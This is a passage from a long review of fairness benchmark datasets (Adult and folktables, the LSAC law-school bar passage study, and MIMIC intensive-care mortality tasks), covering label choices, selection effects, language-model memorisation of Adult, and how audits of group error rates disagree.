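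Raising the income threshold also changed the trade-off between fairness measures. With the method that changes the training, the gap in true positive rate grew steadily as the threshold rose, even though the method was enforcing demographic parity. Arithmetic can explain at least part of this. Suppose a model ranks everybody perfectly but has to flag the same percentage of men and women. If 90 percent of men and 80 percent of women are above a low threshold, and the model flags 85 percent of each group, it finds all the women above the threshold and 94 percent of the men. If 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women are above a high threshold, and the model flags 20 percent of each group, it still finds all the women but only 67 percent of the men.

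At the highest thresholds, so few people had a positive label that the confidence intervals for the true positive rates became very wide, which made it hard to tell which method was better. Ding and colleagues got similar results when they set the second and third methods to equalise true positive rates instead. LFR can't do this without modification.

LFR was tuned at $50,000 and kept the same settings at the other income thresholds, so some of its variation may be due to poor tuning. But the gaps also changed without any mitigation, so tuning can't be the whole explanation. The experiment used only one type of model and compared only men with women. A fairness gap reported on Adult is measured at a single, rather extreme income threshold.

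### Folktables, the intended replacement

Ding and colleagues also built new datasets from the American Community Survey (ACS). The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and they must answer it by law. Ding and colleagues' software package, folktables, downloads the records and turns them into five prediction tasks. The row counts and accuracies below are for the whole country in 2018.

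| Task | Label | People included | Rows | Accuracy of predicting the commoner label | Accuracy of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 | 1,599,229 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,127,446 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
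| ACSEmployment | Employed | Aged 16 to 90 | 2,320,013 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | Employed, over 16 | 1,428,642 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Each task is available for the 50 states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. Researchers can therefore check whether a result holds in more than one place or year, which they can't do with Adult.

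Results varied widely between states. On ACSIncome, LFR reduced the demographic parity difference between white and Black people by about ten points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Group-specific cut-offs lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. When the team trained models in California, Texas, Indiana or New York and tested them in other states, accuracy and the racial gap could each rise or fall. A model adjusted to reach demographic parity in the state where it was trained could lose it in another state.

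Time mattered less. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, but the racial gap barely changed, with or without mitigation. This is encouraging, although the test covered only four years, all before the pandemic.

The team also compared a single national model with separate models for each state. With group-specific cut-offs, both approaches nearly eliminated the racial gap, and the state models were one point more accurate. They had about the same advantage without mitigation, so this advantage probably comes from fitting each state separately and has little to do with where the mitigation happens.

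Disparities also did not shrink with more data or the passage of time. The gap in true positive rate between white and Black people was 11.5 points on the 1994 reconstruction and 14.8 points on ACSIncome in 2018, which has 32 times as many people. This comparison is weak evidence about progress, because about 37 percent of people in ACSIncome had incomes above $50,000, compared with 24 percent in Adult, and gaps changed with the threshold in the threshold experiment.

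The new tasks fix some of Adult's problems. ACSIncome does not use the survey weight as a feature, and its relationship column has a single code for "husband/wife", so the column no longer reveals a spouse's sex. Users can also choose the income threshold, but the default is still $50,000 to keep the task comparable with Adult.

ACSPublicCoverage has a column for whether a person gave birth in the past year, which is blank for all men, so it reveals the sex of people between 15 and 50. On ACSMobility, logistic regression is 73.7 percent accurate, only 0.1 percentage points better than always predicting the more common label. The model learns so little on this task that it is hard to measure how much a fairness method reduces accuracy. Ding and colleagues point out that the data cover only the United States. They intend the tasks for testing algorithms, not for studying inequality in work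 or health.

Researchers have widely adopted folktables, but mostly as an addition to Adult. The *ACSIncome* page in the manual of Fairlearn, a popular fairness software package, presents the task as an improved alternative. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) uses Adult because it is one of three datasets that serve as a de facto benchmark, and adds three folktables tasks because of the old datasets' problems. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) likewise uses Adult and German Credit alongside two folktables tasks. Two papers from 2026, *FairRF* and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, test on Adult but not on folktables.

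People are also starting to use the name ACSIncome for different files, as happened with COMPAS. Fairlearn's version has 1,664,500 rows, about 65,000 more than the version in the original paper. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2024) use only the 2018 California data, which has 195,665 rows.

### Adult in the training data of language models

Large language models are trained on text, much of it from the web. A table saved as a CSV file is also text, and copies of Adult are widely available online. If the file was in a model's training data, a test on Adult may measure what the model has memorized rather than how well it predicts.

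In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) devised four tests for verbatim memorisation. In the header test, they give a model the first few rows of a file and ask for the next ones. The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file. In the feature completion test, they hide one nearly unique value in a row, which in Adult is the survey weight, and ask the model to fill it in. The first token test checks only the first piece of the next row.

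When given the start of the Adult file, GPT-4 reproduced the next seven rows exactly, including the survey weights. It could not have done this from knowledge about incomes alone. But when tested at random places in the file, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 completed any of 250 rows or recovered any of 250 hidden weights. They got the first token right 24 and 27 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 26 percent for the best statistical guess. By contrast, GPT-4 completed 222 of 250 rows of the Titanic passenger list.

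So these models can recite the beginning of Adult, which often appears in programming notebooks online, but there is no sign that they memorised the rest. Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern in four large open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, while the small OLMo 7B failed both the header and the row completion test. They caution that a model that fails a test may still have memorised the file, since the right prompt might extract it.

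Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, ran the four tests on six other models, most of them small, and got no correct answers on Adult. They consider the tests too coarse. In their own tests, a model chooses the right values for hidden cells from five options, or picks the real row out of five. They repeat the questions on altered copies of the data, including one with anonymous column names and codes, to separate knowledge of the file from general knowledge.

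The team found clear contamination in four of eight datasets and writes that its results contradict the finding that Adult was clean. However, its minimum standard for contamination is that a model does better than random guessing on the original data. A model could meet that standard on Adult without ever having processed the file, for example by working out that a husband is male. The team treats beating its stronger baselines, which use each column's statistics, as better evidence.

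In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), the language model Qwen2.5-32b showed partial familiarity with Adult. It recognised the dataset from its file name and described what researchers use it for, but did not reproduce the exact column names.

To find out how much memorisation helps, Bordt and colleagues gave the models 20 labelled records and asked them to predict the label of another. They presented the same data in four formats, each harder to recognise than the last. For comparison, they used an ACSIncome file built from the 2022 survey, which was too new to be widely available online. GPT-4's accuracy, with a standard error of one or two points, was as follows:

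| Format | Adult | ACSIncome (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, with the dataset named | 81% | 78% |
| Digits changed slightly | 81% | 78% |
| Columns and values renamed, dataset not named | 79% | 77% |
| All names removed and numbers rescaled | 63% | 57% |

Across five well-known datasets, making the data harder to recognise lowered accuracy by about six points on average. Most of that drop came from the Titanic dataset and a small wine dataset. On Adult, GPT-4 lost only two points before the last format, which also removes the meaning of the columns. Its accuracy on Adult isn't impressive, because predicting a low income for everybody is right 76 percent of the time and an ordinary logistic regression reached 86 percent.

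Papers often don't compare a model's results with simply predicting the most common label. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) checked five papers on language models for tables, and none made this comparison. They also re-tested Tabula-8B, a model whose training data are public. On yes-or-no tasks, it beat predicting the most common label by a median of 2.5 points. They searched the training data and found complete copies of some test data, as well as indirect leaks that an ordinary check for duplicate rows would miss.

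All of this concerns recall and accuracy, and the effect on fairness results is less certain. If a model had memorized the test labels, it would make fewer errors, and the gaps between groups would be a poor guide to how it treats new people. The evidence that this happens with Adult is weak.

It seems more likely that a language model has picked up the correlations between Adult's columns. When Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to invent rows for Adult, the correlations resembled the real ones. Such a model may reproduce the link between sex and income in 1994, especially if the prompt uses Adult's column names. Its demographic parity difference would then partly reflect the 1994 survey and could differ from the gap on applicants today. This is a reason for caution about fairness tests that prompt a language model with Adult, such as those by Li and colleagues.

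Renaming the columns and leaving out the dataset's name are easy precautions. Restricted access may also help, since Bordt and colleagues found no memorisation of a credit dataset that requires registration, and MIMIC's access rules are stricter. Switching to the usual ACSIncome file helps less than it did, because its 2018 data have been online for years. But folktables can build the same task from a later survey, as Bordt and colleagues did, so evaluators could test a current model on a year that its training data do not cover.

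## How a bar exam study became the law-school dataset

Unlike Adult, the law-school dataset began with a question about race. In the late 1980s, critics of affirmative action in American law schools claimed that most of the minority students it brought in either flunked out or never passed the bar exam. Nobody had national figures to check this. In 1989, the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), a nonprofit that provides services to law schools, agreed to fund a study. *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* (Wightman, 1998) reported the results.

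### Who stayed in the study

Of the 172 accredited law schools on the US mainland, 163 took part. In the fall of 1991, they gave their new students a questionnaire and a consent form for the release of their grades and bar exam results. LSAC then followed the students through law school and up to five sittings of the exam.

| People | Who they are |
|---|---|
| About 40,000 | Everyone who started law school in fall 1991 |
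| 29,234 | Those who returned the questionnaire |
| 27,478 | Those who also signed the consent form |
| 24,814 | Those who had graduated when the study ended |
| 23,103 | Graduates with a known bar result |

Most of the 2,664 participants who hadn't graduated had dropped out. Black students made up 6.8 percent of participants but 5.9 percent of those with a bar result, mainly because they left law school at a higher rate.

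The study also lacks a bar exam result for 1,711 graduates. Wightman found no difference between them and the others large enough to matter in practice, but their first-year grades were about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. Law-school grades predicted the bar result better than anything else she examined, so the graduates without results probably failed somewhat more often.

Fourteen states declined to share results, so LSAC relied on the schools and on published lists of people who had passed. Those lists omit people who failed, so they could miss a failed first attempt, but by Wightman's count this affected at most 64 people.

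| Group | People | Passed first time | Passed eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19,285 | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Black | 1,368 | 61.4% | 77.6% |
| Asian American | 961 | 80.7% | 91.9% |
| Hispanic | 520 | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| Mexican American | 398 | 75.9% | 88.4% |
| Puerto Rican | 128 | 69.5% | 79.7% |
| American Indian | 107 | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| Other | 319 | 83.1% | 91.5% |
| All | 23,086 | 88.6% | 94.8% |

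Men and women passed the bar exam at nearly the same rate. Wightman concluded that the eventual pass rates of students of color justified admitting people on more than their grades and test scores.

### One name, several labels

The difference between first-time and eventual pass rates explains why 11 percent of students fail in one version of the dataset and only 5 percent in another. Le Quy and colleagues label students by whether they passed on the first try. In their file, 92.1 percent of white students and 72.3 percent of the others pass, close to the study's first-time rates. The 95 percent pass rate in the file that Balagopalan and colleagues used matches the study's eventual rate.

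The choice between predicting first-attempt and eventual bar passage matters for fairness because many people who failed at first passed later. In the full study, the gap in pass rates between white examinees and everyone else is 20 points for first attempts and 11 points for eventual passage. Two papers that both predict "bar passage" can therefore start from very different racial gaps.

Other researchers predict a student's grade average instead. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses the average from the first year of law school, and *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) uses the average over all of law school.

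| Rows | Used by | Columns | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,427 | Balagopalan and colleagues | 8 features | Passing the bar, apparently at any attempt |
| 20,798 | Le Quy and colleagues | 12, including the label | Passing the bar on the first try |
| 21,790 | Kusner and colleagues | Race, sex, admission test score, college grades and first-year grades | First-year grade average |
| 22,407 | *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* | Race, sex, test score, college grades, full-time or part-time study and law-school grades | Law-school grade average |

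All four versions have fewer people than the 23,103 with a bar result, presumably because researchers removed students with missing values. *Fair Classification via Transformer Neural Networks* (2022), which follows Le Quy and colleagues' processing, says the 20,798 rows were left after cleaning. But *Bias Begins with Data* lists a 12-column file under Le Quy's name with only 18,692 rows, along with a 39-column file that has the same 22,407 rows as the last version in the table.

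### Students, not applicants

Everyone in the study had already enrolled in law school, and the data contain no rejected applicants or admission decisions. Papers still often call this admissions data. Le Quy and colleagues write that it contains "law school admission records", Balagopalan and colleagues give the setting as college admissions, and *FairPFN* (2025) refers to about 30,000 law school applicants.

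Some datasets called "Law School" do contain admissions records, which adds to the confusion. The one in *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) has over 100,000 applications to 25 schools from 2005 to 2007, although the paper cites Wightman as the source. Project SEAPHE, which collected those applications, also hosts a copy of the bar study. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024) uses a third "Law School" dataset, made up of details that applicants reported to a website, with a label for whether a school accepted them.

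An invented example shows why the difference matters. A school admits every applicant who has a high test score, strong references, or both. Groups A and B each have 400 applicants. Half of each group has strong references, but fewer applicants in B have high test scores. The last column gives the chance that an applicant would pass the bar if admitted.

| Test score | References | Group A | Group B | Chance of passing |
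|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 100 | 40 | 90% |
| High | Weak | 100 | 40 | 70% |
| Low | Strong | 100 | 160 | 70% |
| Low | Weak | 100 | 160 | 50% |

The school rejects everyone in the last row. Among all applicants, 80 percent of high scorers and 60 percent of low scorers would pass. Among admitted students, the rates are 80 and 70 percent, so the test looks half as informative as it is. The gap in pass rates between the groups also shrinks from 6 points to about 3.

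Selection has also created a link between race and references among admitted students. References were equally strong in both groups of applicants, but 67 percent of admitted students in A and 83 percent in B have strong ones, because more people in B needed them to get in. If the dataset doesn't record references, race now partly predicts them.

Suppose the school trains a model on its students' test scores and uses it to choose among next year's applicants. The training data contains no cases from the last row, so the model will give every low scorer a 70 percent chance of passing, when the true figure for low-scoring applicants is 60 percent.

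Real selection was messier than in the example because each school had its own standards and most had affirmative action programmes, which can weaken or reverse the effect. So it's hard to say which way selection distorts the figures. Wightman found that among students with below-average scores on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), 87 percent of white and 58 percent of Black examinees passed the first time. Among those at or above the average, the pass rates were 95 and 88 percent. Part of the wider gap among below-average scorers arises because the Black students in that group had lower scores than the white students. The rest can't be assumed to match the gap among all applicants with those scores.

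A second selection happens at graduation, because students who drop out never get a bar result. A school therefore can't use a model trained on this label to predict who is likely to finish.

### Columns from after admission

Some versions contain information that no admissions office could have. Four of the 11 features listed by Le Quy and colleagues record how students did once they were in law school:

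- `decile1b`, the student's class rank by tenths in the first year
- `decile3`, the same for the third year
- `zfygpa`, the first-year grade average
- `zgpa`, the grade average over all of law school

A fifth column, `tier`, seems to group the law schools that students attended, so it partly reflects which schools let them in.

Law-school grades are reasonable inputs to a model that warns third-year students who may fail the bar, but in a model meant to represent admissions, they reveal much about the outcome that isn't known when students apply. Wightman found that passing the bar on the first attempt had a correlation of about 0.4 with law-school grades, 0.30 with LSAT scores and 0.18 with college grades.

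Published results may show the effect. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) predicts eventual bar passage from LSAT score, college grades, socioeconomic status, gender and race, with an AUROC of 0.79. Balagopalan and colleagues reached about 0.89 with the same kind of model, without using race. Having law-school grades among their features would explain the higher score, though other differences between the files could also contribute.

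Law-school grades also reflect disparities that arise during law school. In *A Forked River Runs Through Law School*, Clydesdale (2004) reanalysed data on the study's 27,478 participants and concluded that law schools widen the academic gaps that exist between racial groups at entry. He notes that LSAC's reports, which were not peer reviewed, reach somewhat different conclusions.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) turn the bar study into an admissions task. They examine the explanations that language models write for people who receive an unfavourable decision. To obtain such decisions, they train a model on the 20,427-row version to predict bar failure, and treat each predicted failure as a rejected application to law school. The model predicts failure for 585 of the 4,086 people in the test set.

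They say that this decision is hypothetical, and that does little harm in a study of how language models write. But all of the rejected applicants are real students who got into law school and graduated. Since only about 5 percent of people in this version of the dataset fail the bar, more than 60 percent of the 585 must have passed, even if the model rejected everyone who failed. The results are therefore little evidence of who a real admissions system would turn away.

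### First-year grades and counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues also imagine a law school choosing among applicants, but they are mainly interested in a new definition of fairness. A prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if its probability distribution would be the same had that person's race or sex been different. Anything that race or sex influences may change in the imagined case, and everything else stays the same.

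It follows that a prediction is fair if it uses only things that race and sex don't affect. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades, which leaves no usable column, so they try two ways of inferring something the dataset doesn't record.

The first, called Fair K, assumes that each student has a level of "knowledge", which follows the same bell curve in every group. It also assumes that knowledge, race and sex together produce the student's college grades, LSAT score and first-year grades. The method estimates each student's knowledge from the data and predicts first-year grades from that estimate alone.

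The second, Fair Add, makes stronger assumptions but is simpler to calculate. It predicts each student's LSAT score from race and sex, does the same for college grades, and keeps only the errors:

LSAT score = constant + effect of race + effect of sex + error

If the expected score is 37 in one group and 31 in another, the method treats a 41 in the first group and a 35 in the second as equal, because both are 4 points above expectation.

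The table compares these methods with two ordinary models. The error is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades.

| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT score, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, LSAT score | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | What race and sex don't predict in college grades and LSAT score | 0.918 |
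| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Kusner and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but the full model was not very accurate to begin with. In Wightman's data, first-year grades have a standard deviation of 0.93, so predicting the average for everybody would give an error of about 0.93. If the 21,790 students have a similar spread, the full model reduces that error by only 6 percent, and Fair K hardly reduces it at all.

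One likely reason is that the study standardised first-year grades within each school. A grade of zero is average for the student's own school, however selective, while LSAT scores are on a single national scale.

To test the ordinary models for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the knowledge model was true, used it to generate students with a different race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the predictions of both ordinary models, but shifted the unaware model's predictions less. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had only a weak estimated effect on grades and scores. This test can't show whether the knowledge model is right. Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions generally can't be proved wrong, even with experiments, and recommend treating the models as provisional.

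The example was still in use in 2024, when *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* applied a different kind of counterfactual to the same causal model and reported that it can lead to different conclusions about which predictors to use.

### Objections to the causal model

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, object to the assumption that unrecorded qualities are distributed alike in every group. Combined with the assumption that nothing else in the model causes race or sex, it treats race and sex as if they were randomly assigned, like treatments in a drug trial. This implies that if the men in the data had been born female, they would on average have the same grades and scores as the women. But some of those men might then never have gone to college or taken the LSAT.

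Fawkes and colleagues base their argument on selection. Birth sex may be close to random in the whole population, but whether someone ends up in a law-school dataset depends on their grades and scores. That generally links sex to unrecorded qualities, as group was linked to references in the invented example. The links would be absent only if selection happened to balance out exactly, and they find no reason to expect that. They discuss only the decision to apply, but admission, consent and graduation add further rounds of selection, which makes the problem worse.

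They also describe a case where the method seems plainly unfair. A student whose disability halves their study time still does well enough to apply to law school. That student is probably exceptional, but the model treats them as average among people without the disability.

If the assumption fails, counterfactual fairness under the model guarantees only demographic parity on the data used to fit the model, and a researcher can achieve demographic parity without a causal model.

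Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal analysis because they find random assignment even less believable for race. A child's race is correlated with the parents' education, income and neighbourhood, and it is unclear which of these should change when we imagine the child as a different race. Kusner and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They treat "race" as shorthand for many more specific causes, and point to experiments that change the names on job applications to alter the race an employer perceives.

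That is a fair answer to the claim that race can't be a cause at all. But changing the name on a law school application would leave the LSAT score unchanged, whereas their model changes the score too. For that to make sense, the imagined change has to happen much earlier in the person's life, and then the person might not have applied to law school.

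## How intensive-care records became the MIMIC prediction tasks

COMPAS, Adult and the law-school data are tables with one row per person. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a database of many linked tables, including tables for admissions, laboratory tests, prescriptions, bedside measurements and billing codes. Before training a model on it, researchers have to choose which patients to include and what to predict, and turn thousands of timed measurements into a fixed set of columns. Two studies of fairness on MIMIC can therefore use quite different patients and features.

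### Two databases from one hospital

All MIMIC records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adults who were in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. Its current version, 1.4, came out in September 2016, according to the MIMIC documentation. MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022 and adds visits to the emergency department. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), the database's official page, reports 364,627 people, of whom 141,175 visited only the emergency department. The intensive-care part has 94,458 stays by 65,366 people. The latest version of MIMIC-IV is 3.1, from October 2024.

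MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both cover 2008 to 2012, so some patients are probably in both. Testing a MIMIC-III finding on MIMIC-IV is therefore not a fully independent check.

The maintainers ask anyone who shares a dataset built from MIMIC to do so under MIMIC's data use agreement. This is one reason for researchers to publish the code that builds their dataset instead of the dataset itself.

To protect privacy, the maintainers shifted each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200. The time between two events in one patient's record is still correct, but two patients who arrived in "2130" may actually have arrived years apart. MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year range for the real date, so researchers can study changes over time only roughly. Everyone over 89 has a listed age of 91.

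Johnson and colleagues deliberately left the data uncleaned to reflect real hospital records, and they warn that some values may be implausible. MIMIC-III also omits most of the ready-made summaries, such as severity scores, that its predecessor included. The MIMIC documentation encourages users to write and share their own scripts to compute them.

### The mortality benchmark

The best-known set of such scripts comes from Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*. They built four prediction tasks from MIMIC-III, including one to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, report that several dozen other teams have reused the mortality task.

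| Intensive-care stays | Which stays they are |
|---|---|
| Over 60,000 | Everything in MIMIC-III |
| 42,276 | Adults who had one intensive-care stay during the hospital admission and did not move between units |
| 21,139 | Those who stayed at least 48 hours and had measurements in that time |

Balagopalan and colleagues used the same number of stays in their study of explanations. The last step removes half of the remaining stays, including everyone who died or left intensive care within two days. If early deaths are more common in one group than in another, the patients who remain are a skewed sample of that group, as law-school graduates are of applicants.

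The label is positive if the patient died before leaving the hospital, even on an ordinary ward. It is positive for 2,797 stays, or 13.2 percent.

The features come from the first 48 hours. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose 17 variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation, blood glucose and scores for how well the patient responds to speech and touch. For logistic regression, they divided each patient's record into seven overlapping periods, such as the whole 48 hours, the first quarter and the last tenth. They calculated each variable's minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements in each period, which gives 17 × 7 × 6 = 714 columns.

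They also trained several versions of an LSTM, a neural network that processes measurements in time order and needs a value for every hour. If nurses recorded a heart rate at 10:05 and 10:50, the script keeps the later one. If nobody recorded one between 11:00 and 12:00, the script copies the last value forward, or fills in a preset "normal" value if there is no earlier one. Extra columns mark which values were measured.

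The scripts fill in many missing values. Röösli and colleagues found that 98 percent of stays have no measurement of capillary refill (how fast colour returns to pressed skin), 81 percent have no height, and 71 percent have no record of the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathed. Heart rate and blood pressure are missing in about 1 percent of stays.

### Race, insurance and age in a hospital database

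Race, insurance, language and marital status come from the hospital's system for admissions, discharges and transfers, so staff presumably enter them when a patient arrives. The MIMIC documentation defines ethnicity as what the patient stated, but some intensive-care patients can't answer questions. According to the documentation, a patient's entries also sometimes change between admissions, which makes sense for marital status but is harder to explain for race.

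According to the MIMIC changelog, the maintainers also changed the language and ethnicity values between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Until version 3.0 of MIMIC-IV, the language column had a question mark for people whose main language was not English, so researchers could not use it to compare, for example, Spanish and Chinese speakers.

Röösli and colleagues found no missing values for sex or insurance in the benchmark, but it is less clear how often race is missing. They sorted all 21,139 stays into Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and other, and 13.8 percent were classed as "other". Since they excluded nobody, this group presumably contains patients of unknown race as well as smaller groups such as American Indians. Its death rate is 18.7 percent, compared with 12.9 percent for white and 9.2 percent for Black patients. One possible reason is that staff more often fail to record race when a patient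 arrives unconscious or dies soon afterwards.

Researchers use insurance as a stand-in for socioeconomic status. The United States has two main public insurance programs: Medicaid, for people with low incomes, and Medicare, for people over 65 or with certain disabilities. Medicare covers 58 percent of the benchmark's stays, Medicaid 9 percent and private insurance 30 percent. If a study compares "public" with "private" insurance, about 87 percent of its public group will be Medicare patients, so it will mostly be comparing older people with younger ones. The death rate is 15.3 percent for Medicare, 10.3 percent for Medicaid and 10.2 percent for private insurance.

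### What the fairness studies measured

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) used doctors' and nurses' notes on 25,879 adults in MIMIC-III who had stayed more than 48 hours. They trained a logistic regression on the 10,000 most common words in the patients' early notes, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81. The error rate was highest for patients of "other" race and lowest for Hispanic patients, even though White patients were by far the largest group.

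They then asked what causes such gaps, by splitting each group's error into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available columns. Bias comes from a model too rigid to fit the group, and variance comes from training on a limited sample. A more flexible model can reduce bias, and more patients can reduce variance, but reducing noise requires new columns. As the team trained on larger samples, errors fell in every group and some gaps between groups narrowed.

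Cancer patients were an exception. Error rates among them ranged from 12 percent for Hispanic patients to 30 percent for those of "other" race, and the team estimated that data from more patients would not help much. It recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead.

Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019), in *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, used the same patients to compare prediction errors by sex and insurance type. Their model had an AUROC of 0.84. Its error rates were higher for women than for men, and much higher for publicly than for privately insured patients. They also used 4,214 notes to predict whether patients at a New England psychiatric hospital would return within 30 days. In that task, error rates were higher for privately insured patients.

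Röösli and colleagues audited the benchmark using the best of Harutyunyan and colleagues' single-task networks. They matched the published AUROC almost exactly, at 0.861. The model ranked risk less accurately among Medicaid patients than among privately insured ones, and less accurately among Black patients than among white ones, with no notable difference between men and women. It also underestimated the risk of Medicare patients.

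In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) trained five neural networks on 43,005 stays. They used each patient's first stay if it lasted between 12 hours and 10 days, and took 164 features from the first 24 hours. They called the models "in general fair", with AUROC differing by at most 0.08 between groups. The models were more accurate for patients under 55 than for older ones. As in the 2018 study, the gaps were wider among cancer patients. One network, AutoInt, had an AUROC of only 0.546 for the smallest group of patients with blood or metastatic cancer, which is little better than guessing.

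| Study | Data | Features | Death rate | AUROC | Groups with worse results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2018) | MIMIC-III, 25,879 patients | Words in notes | 13.8% | 0.81 | "Other" race |
| Chen and colleagues (2019) | Same patients | Words in notes | 13.8% | 0.84 | Women, publicly insured |
| Röösli and colleagues | MIMIC-III, 21,139 stays | 17 variables over 48 hours | 13.2% | 0.86 | Black patients, Medicaid |
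| Meng and colleagues | MIMIC-IV, 43,005 stays | 164 features over 24 hours | About 7% | 0.90 to 0.96 | Older patients |

Work on MIMIC-IV has since turned to narrower groups of patients. *Machine learning-based mortality prediction in critically ill patients with hypertension* (2025) compares several models for people with high blood pressure, finds that gradient boosting predicts best, and suggests that using fewer, well-chosen features may make models fairer. This suggestion and the 2018 advice to collect more columns seem to conflict, but could both be right because some columns are informative about every group and others mostly help with one. The hypertension models still need testing at other hospitals.

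### Why the studies disagree

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Both studies by Chen and colleagues compare overall error rates, which depend heavily on the share of each group that dies. The benchmark model in Röösli and colleagues' audit predicted 25.5 percent of the deaths and wrongly flagged 2.1 percent of the survivors. A model with those same rates in both insurance groups would be wrong about 12.7 percent of the publicly insured patients in the benchmark and 9.5 percent of the privately insured ones, only because more of the publicly insured die.

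This probably accounts for much of the insurance gap in the 2019 study, and for its reversal in the psychiatric data, where privately insured patients returned more often. Chen and colleagues (2019) mention these base rates, but they also suggest that notes work better for the group that uses a type of care more regularly. They say publicly insured patients use intensive care more regularly, yet that group had the most errors in their results, which is evidence against their suggestion.

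Base rates explain less of the gap between the sexes. In the benchmark, 13.5 percent of women and 13.0 percent of men died, so the same calculation gives a difference of less than half a point. The notes may contain less useful information about women, or the death rates of women and men may differ more in the larger group of patients used in the 2019 study.

In the 2018 study, false negative rates were similar across racial groups except for Asian patients, who had a low false negative rate and a high false positive rate. This suggests that differences in death rates caused part of the differences in overall error. But death rates can't explain why error rates were very different for Black and Hispanic patients, because similar shares of the two groups died (10.9 and 10.3 percent, respectively).

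Röösli and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both compared AUROC, so the choice of measure isn't why only one of them found a clear disadvantage for Black patients. Their patients and features also differed. Meng and colleagues included shorter stays and excluded people with unknown attributes from the fairness analysis. They also used far more features, which may have reduced the noise for groups that 17 variables describe poorly. Chance may also have played a part, because the benchmark's test set probably includes only about 30 deaths of Black patients.

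Some of the extra features are questionable. Meng and colleagues gave their models 33 flags for other illnesses, based on hospital billing codes for diagnoses. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that these codes have no timestamps in MIMIC-III, so it is unclear when each diagnosis was made. If the same is true in MIMIC-IV, a flag for kidney failure may describe something that happened after the first 24 hours. Using law-school grades to model admissions raises a similar problem. Including such later information could make the models look more accurate, and perhaps fairer, than they would be in clinical use.

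The studies also group insurance differently. Meng and colleagues combined Medicare and Medicaid, while Röösli and colleagues found a disadvantage specifically for Medicaid. Johnson and colleagues expanded the insurance categories in version 3.0 of the dataset to include private insurance, self-payment and others. Meng and colleagues used version 0.4, so their "private" group may have included everyone without Medicare or Medicaid.

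### The same model at Stanford

Röösli and colleagues also tested the benchmark model on 6,407 intensive-care stays at Stanford from 2014 to 2019, after applying the same exclusions. They then retrained it from scratch on the Stanford data.

| | Trained and tested in Boston | Trained in Boston, tested at Stanford | Trained and tested at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
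| Share of deaths found | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Death rate in test data | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Medicaid compared with private | Worse | No clear difference | Worse |
| Black compared with white | Worse | Worse | Worse |

At Stanford, the Boston model still ranked patients by risk fairly well, but it predicted an average risk of 7.0 percent, while 10.2 percent of patients died. It underestimated risk more for women than for men, a difference that was absent in Boston.

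The disadvantage for Black patients appeared in all three tests, so it is the audit's best-supported fairness finding. The last test adds little evidence, however, because the Stanford data include only 354 stays by Black patients. If the team held back the same share for testing as in Boston, about four of the Black patients in the test set died. The Medicaid gap disappeared when the Boston model was applied to the Stanford data and reappeared after retraining, so it depends on more than the model.

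Stanford is a fairly easy test, because it is another wealthy teaching hospital, as Röösli and colleagues acknowledge. A small public hospital would probably differ more from the Boston hospital in its patients, equipment and record-keeping.

### When the measurements themselves are unequal

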